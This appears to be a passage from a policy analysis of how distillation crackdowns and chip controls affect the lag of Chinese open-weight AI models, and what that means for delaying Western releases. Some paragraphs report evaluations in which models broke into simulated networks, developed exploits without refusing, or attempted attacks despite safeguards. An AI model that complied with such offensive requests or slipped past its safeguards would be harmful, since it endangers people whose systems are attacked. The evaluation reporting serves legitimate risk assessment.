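The June figures come from a letter to two US senators. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, people linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which an ordinary customer could easily reach, so a single account would be hard to spot. The September figures, reported in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), may include the earlier Alibaba campaign. Some of the increase could also come from better detection.

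Some of the evidence about who was responsible is specific. TechInformed reports that details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Nearly all the exchanges in the February accusation came from MiniMax and Moonshot, and very few came from DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies.

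Anthropic can count the questions that rivals ask Claude, but it can't see how much the answers improve their models. In October, the technology news site The Information linked an American model's outputs more closely to Chinese models. Its *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* cited people with direct knowledge who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) names the resulting models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of V4.1 Flash. Both came out less than two months after Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model at command-line work but trailed far behind on expert questions, which fits the pattern of narrow skills.

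DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not commented on the report a day later, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Some Chinese researchers have been more open. Zhang Chi, who had worked at ByteDance, said he thought the gap was growing partly because of too much reliance on distillation.

The accusations don't show that Chinese companies do little research of their own. Chan (2026) told Congress that distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, and pointed to published research that American researchers recognise as original. DeepSeek's sparse attention, for example, is a change to a model's design, which no developer could have copied from Claude's answers.

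### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls the evidence patchy. His tentative estimate, that distillation makes compute go several times further but less than ten times, rests on a few indirect comparisons:

- **R1's students.** On GPQA, distillation gave the Qwen models scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more. So large a difference suggests that results on one benchmark say little about general ability.
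- **Olmo 3.** This open model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound for this case.
- **OpenAI's mini models.** GPT-5 mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

These cases measure savings in compute, text and parameters, which are hard to convert into one another. A better experiment than any of these would train the same large base model twice with the same amount of compute, once with a closed model's answers and once without, and test both versions on private questions.

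The amount of data is less of an obstacle. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. That is about 7,700 tokens for each of its 13 million exchanges. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have produced nearly 1.2 trillion tokens, or 8% as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Alibaba's exchanges may have been shorter, and a careful developer would discard many of the answers.

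If Ho's estimate is right, distillation explains much of how Chinese companies keep up, since even a threefold gain would roughly halve their predicted lag.

### The crackdown and GLM-5.5

American companies had to act against distillation largely on their own. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that US export controls did not cover it as of June. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI began policing it much more aggressively, according to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information. Chinese researchers say the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models now give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text.

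Weaker answers could do more damage than refusals, because a developer notices a refusal but may train on a weaker answer without realising it. Checking every answer takes time and compute, which reduces the savings from distillation.

So far the crackdown has partly shifted this training from one American company's models to another's. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Chinese developers turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* (The Information) reports that many switched to Google's models after OpenAI also cracked down. Chinese companies will therefore keep some access to answers from frontier models unless Google takes similar measures.

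The clearest reported effect of safeguards against distillation is on Z.ai. The Business Times reports that the company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so by the 26th. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. The new rule on rented chips can hardly have caused the original delay, because it had been in force for only a week and gave existing data centres until February to comply. The same person expected the rule to cause further delay.

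This is useful evidence, but it comes from one anonymous person, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A model with three trillion parameters could also be delayed by ordinary technical problems or an existing chip shortage at Z.ai.

### The nine-month estimate

The most widely repeated forecast of a wider gap comes from discussions inside DeepSeek in October 2026, which The Information reported in November in *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. According to Parekh's account of that article, the researchers estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies shut off distillation completely.

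This forecast is about distillation, not chips, and the researchers made it weeks before Washington announced its rule on rented chips. Later coverage mixed the two issues. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), for example, mentions a lag of up to nine months alongside both export controls and the distillation crackdown. Parekh attributes the figure to the DeepSeek researchers, and Ahmed's figure is probably the same one, so the two shouldn't count as separate forecasts.

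The estimate also assumes a complete crackdown, which had not happened while Gemini's outputs were still available for training. A partial crackdown should widen the gap by less. The published account gives no method, date or benchmark, and it covers all Chinese models, not only open ones. The researchers' starting point is reasonable for general ability, where Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for open models in early 2026. In cyber, open models already trailed by six to seven months in October, so a nine-month lag would be a much smaller change.

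As a rough check, the lag formula implies that an extra three to six months of lag at current growth rates means 2.7 to 7 times less effective compute. That is close to Ho's estimate of the benefit of distillation. With the slower growth rates, the factor would be about 1.9 to 3.5. Nine months is therefore plausible, though the agreement could be luck because Ho's estimate is so uncertain.

*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported that Liang blamed the gap mainly on a lack of compute. Both explanations could be right. If distillation has been making up for part of the chip shortage, losing it would expose more of the lag the shortage causes.

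### Separating distillation from chips

A company could replace some of the lost answers by running more experiments and reinforcement learning of its own, but only if it had plenty of chips. The table shows the lag the formula predicts at current growth rates if distillation makes Chinese compute three times as effective. The higher compute ratio, 26 to 1, is the projection for the end of 2028 if China relies on its own chips.

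| | American compute advantage of 10 to 1 | Advantage of 26 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| With distillation | 4 months | 7 months |
| Without distillation | 7 months | 10 months |

In the formula, losing distillation and losing foreign chips each add about three months to the lag, so one can't tell from the lag alone which loss caused it. The formula adds the two effects together, but losing both could be worse than that, because generating replacement data takes inference chips that a company also needs for its customers.

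The timing makes the causes even harder to separate. The crackdown on distillation began in September, and two months later Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China and the rule on rented chips took effect. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. Its next major model will probably be trained with fewer American chips and fewer outputs from American models.

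tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that come from the United States. Smuggled chips and distillation both belong to the American part, along with training environments that Chinese companies buy and knowledge that employees bring home. The two writers single out distillation because it may matter a lot and looks relatively easy to stop. If they are right, American companies could widen the gap without any change in chip policy.

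Testing base models separately from finished ones would give the most useful evidence of whether a chip shortage or the loss of distillation is slowing Chinese models. A chip shortage should slow the improvement of base models, because pre-training needs so much compute. Losing distillation should mainly affect post-training, and therefore performance on coding and agentic tasks. If Chinese base models keep improving at their past rate while the finished models fall further behind on those tasks, the loss of distillation is the more likely cause. The test is imperfect because developers can also pre-train on text written by other models.

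Comparing Alibaba with Moonshot would help too. Alibaba allegedly made by far the most use of Claude, but it has its own data centres in China, while Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips abroad. If Alibaba's models fall behind as fast as Moonshot's, that would suggest distillation was important. If Moonshot falls behind much faster, chips are probably the main reason.

A wider gap might also mean only that Chinese companies haven't yet learned a new method. SemiAnalysis finds that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles: it opens when a leading company introduces a new kind of model, as OpenAI did with reasoning, and closes as others work out how to copy it. If all Chinese companies fell behind at once, just after such an advance, that might be the explanation.

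## What a wider gap would do for delayed Western releases

A wider gap would help a Western developer that delays its open releases, but only if the delay is long enough to use the extra time. Suppose the developer withholds a model's weights for D months, and another company publishes an equally capable open model after L months. The capability stays out of general circulation until the earlier of the two releases, so the protective window is the smaller of the two numbers:

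protective window in months = min(D, L)

| Delay (D) | Lag (L) | Protective window | Months of delay that protect nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 or 9 | 3 | 0 |

If a developer delays its release by 12 months, an increase in the Chinese lag from four months to nine more than doubles the window. A developer that delays by three months gains nothing, because its own release ends the window in both cases. One that delays by six months gains two of the five extra months and would have to delay longer to get the rest.

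Epoch AI puts the average lag for open models in 2026 at four months. Researchers at DeepSeek reportedly expected a nine-month lag if American companies shut off distillation completely. A chip shortage alone would probably widen the lag less. If China had to rely on its own chips, the lag formula predicts about three extra months by the end of 2028, so a 12-month release delay would provide seven months of protection instead of four.

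### Measuring the lag from the withheld model

L is the time until an open model matches the withheld model, which may be well behind the frontier. Suppose a developer finishes a model in April that matches the best closed model from January. If open models trail the frontier by four months, an equal open model appears in May and L is one month. If they trail by nine months, it appears in October and L is six months. With a four-month gap, L would be zero for a developer more than four months behind the frontier, because an open model would already match its own.

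OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably in that position. Epoch AI scores it at 140.8 and scores an open model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier at 145.8. Holding back gpt-oss-120b would have done little to keep the public from getting a model of its general ability.

Open models take longer to match a model that is ahead of the trend. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged Claude Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If open models had stayed six months behind the old trend, they would have needed about 13 months to match its skill at exploiting flaws.

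Later progress at the frontier doesn't lengthen the window for a developer withholding a model at April's level. The frontier has advanced a lot since April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### Lags in hacking and biology

For a developer worried about hacking, a general index can mislead in either direction. The table compares the two for four Chinese open models.

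| Open model | General lag, months | Cyber lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 (CAISI) | 5 on short tasks (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 (CAISI) | 4 (CAISI), 4–7 (AISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 6–7 (Epoch AI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 (Artificial Analysis) | About 5 (AISI) |

CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Epoch AI's indexes put open models further behind in hacking than overall, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap also depends on the type of hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short, separate tasks. On a long simulated attack, the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

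Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most useful case for judging a delay. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights in early November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

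In June, AISI official Andrew Strait said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, that meant an open model might match it between September and November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro met that schedule. In that case, Mythos Preview's window lasted about seven months from the announcement, or just over eight from when Anthropic's staff first had access.

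Seven months is much shorter than the 13 months that the trend in exploiting flaws suggests. One possible reason is that attacking a network also takes planning and persistence, which open models may have learned faster than writing exploits. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 solved none of the problems in the hardest set the company used, though it made progress on some. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. Open models have therefore not yet caught up with a company that is withholding a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

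The nine-month estimate may also not apply well to hacking. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude should contain few examples of advanced hacking. If Chinese models learned most of their hacking skills in other ways, a crackdown on distillation would increase their lag in hacking by less than their general lag. It would probably still have some effect, because programming skills learned from Claude could help with hacking.

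Chinese developers can lengthen the cyber lag themselves. Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's result suggests that the cut was too small to keep the model from matching Mythos 5, though the model might have been even better without it.

The evidence on biology is much thinner, and no one seems to have published an estimate of the lag in months. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, compared an early version of GPT-5.5 with leading open and closed models in April 2026. The early version came first or close to first on tests of expert knowledge and outscored every human expert, but results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American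 models did. That test measured the model's willingness to answer, and CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Some specialised open tools don't lag behind the frontier at all. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes RFdiffusion3, a protein-design program that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025. Withholding an equivalent program would protect nothing, because anyone can already use this one. Withholding a general model that can plan laboratory work could still give some protection, but its developer can't assume that open models will take as long to catch up in biology as in hacking.

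### What defenders can do with more months

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example of using the window. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The organisations had to find the flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. A better model speeds up finding and fixing flaws, but hospitals and small businesses may take months to install the fixes.

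The third step has also become more urgent, as the GLM-5.3 attacks on unpatched copies of Firefox showed. A longer lag would therefore be especially useful if defenders spent the extra months getting fixes installed.

Six months after Anthropic's announcement, defenders were still far from finished fixing flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, including some in the software-development platform GitLab. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were strained, which he takes as a sign that the system was working, and he expects the number of known flaws to take a long time to level off. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights days after he wrote. Another five months would probably have let defenders fix many more of these flaws, though the strain on responders might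 have slowed repairs.

Defences against biological attacks generally take longer to build than software fixes, so extra months might matter more for biodefence. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports that OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, to vetted biodefence partners. But a few months won't be enough to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

A longer lag only delays the spread of a capability. Five extra months help a lot if defenders can repair most of the exposed systems in that time, but very little if the danger will be just as great afterward.

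### Rivals outside China and stolen weights

L depends on when the first equal open model is released by a developer in any country, and export controls don't restrict American or European developers. If Chinese open models fell nine months behind but an American company released an equal open model after six months, the window would be six months.

American open models have so far rarely been strong enough to end the window first. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed model from six months earlier, and Alibaba had already published a better model. If Chinese companies were nine months behind, an American open model with a six-month lag would end the window first.

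A single company's decision could shorten the window further. Meta's Muse Spark, offered only as a service, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, two months after the first closed model reached that level. Kimi K3 reached it in July. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag at that level would have been about two months instead of more than five. Western developers that want a long window therefore also depend on other Western developers not publishing comparable weights sooner.

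A chip shortage would offer little protection against theft, because someone who stole a withheld model would need chips to run it but not to train it. A wider gap would make theft more valuable, since the thief would otherwise have to wait longer for an open model with the same capability. If a government stole the weights and kept them secret, everyone else would still have to wait, but if the thief published them, the wait would end for everyone that day. A developer that plans a 12-month delay therefore has to keep the weights secure for all 12 months.

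### Chinese companies that stop publishing

Open models could also fall further behind the frontier if Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba already does with some of its own. Z.ai is holding back GLM-5.4's weights until it has done more safety work. Moonshot AI still publishes quickly. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it introduced the model on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

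If one company stops releasing open models, the lag changes little as long as others keep releasing theirs. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index when it came out at the end of March 2026, less than a point above the best open model. Z.ai's open GLM-5.1 passed it a week later. The lag would grow substantially only if most of the leading companies closed their models, or if Beijing forced them to.

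In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new limits on overseas access to China's top AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also excludes technology that is already public.

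*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for such releases by 22 October. In July, executives told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's closed models reflected a business decision. A general ban on open release therefore looks unlikely for now.

But a licensing system would let Beijing hold back particular models later, and hacking is an obvious reason to do so. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. If the ministry refused licences for the models best at hacking, the cyber lag for open models would grow even if Chinese companies had all the chips they wanted. Anyone judging American export controls by that lag would then overestimate their effect.

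Attackers might still be able to use a closed Chinese model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop exploits in a set of ten tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. If Z.ai or Moonshot offered similar models only as services, the company could monitor and block users, but outsiders would depend on its willingness to do so.

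### The costs of delay

Critics of delay argue that it keeps useful models from people who would do good with them. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, which needs access to a model's internal workings. Organisations can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to anyone. Defenders with little money can also run many more tests with an open model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

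Hugging Face has already used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

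Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, while most hospitals need someone else to fix their software first. Developers can answer part of the critics' objection by giving vetted researchers and defenders early access to a model without publishing it. That doesn't help unvetted researchers or small companies the developer has never heard of.

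The commercial objection is that Western developers lose users to Chinese rivals while they wait. With a 12-month delay and a four-month lag, a Chinese model would be the only open one at that level for eight months. Users would build products on it, and some wouldn't switch when the Western model appeared. A nine-month lag would cut that period to three months. A wider gap would therefore make a long delay more protective and reduce the number of users lost, although some would choose a weaker Chinese model even before Chinese models caught up.

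A developer could avoid much of the wasted delay by withholding the weights for up to 12 months but publishing them earlier if an equally capable open model appeared. It would publish soon after four months if that were the lag, or soon after nine months if the lag were that long. Testing whether the open model was equally capable would add some time. AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 about a month after Kimi's weights came out.

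Such a rule would have to cover each dangerous capability separately. Suppose a Chinese model matches the withheld one in hacking after five months but would need ten to match it in biology. Publishing after five months would give up five months of protection in biology. The developer would have to wait until the withheld model was matched in both, and without good estimates of the biology lag, it couldn't predict how long that would take.
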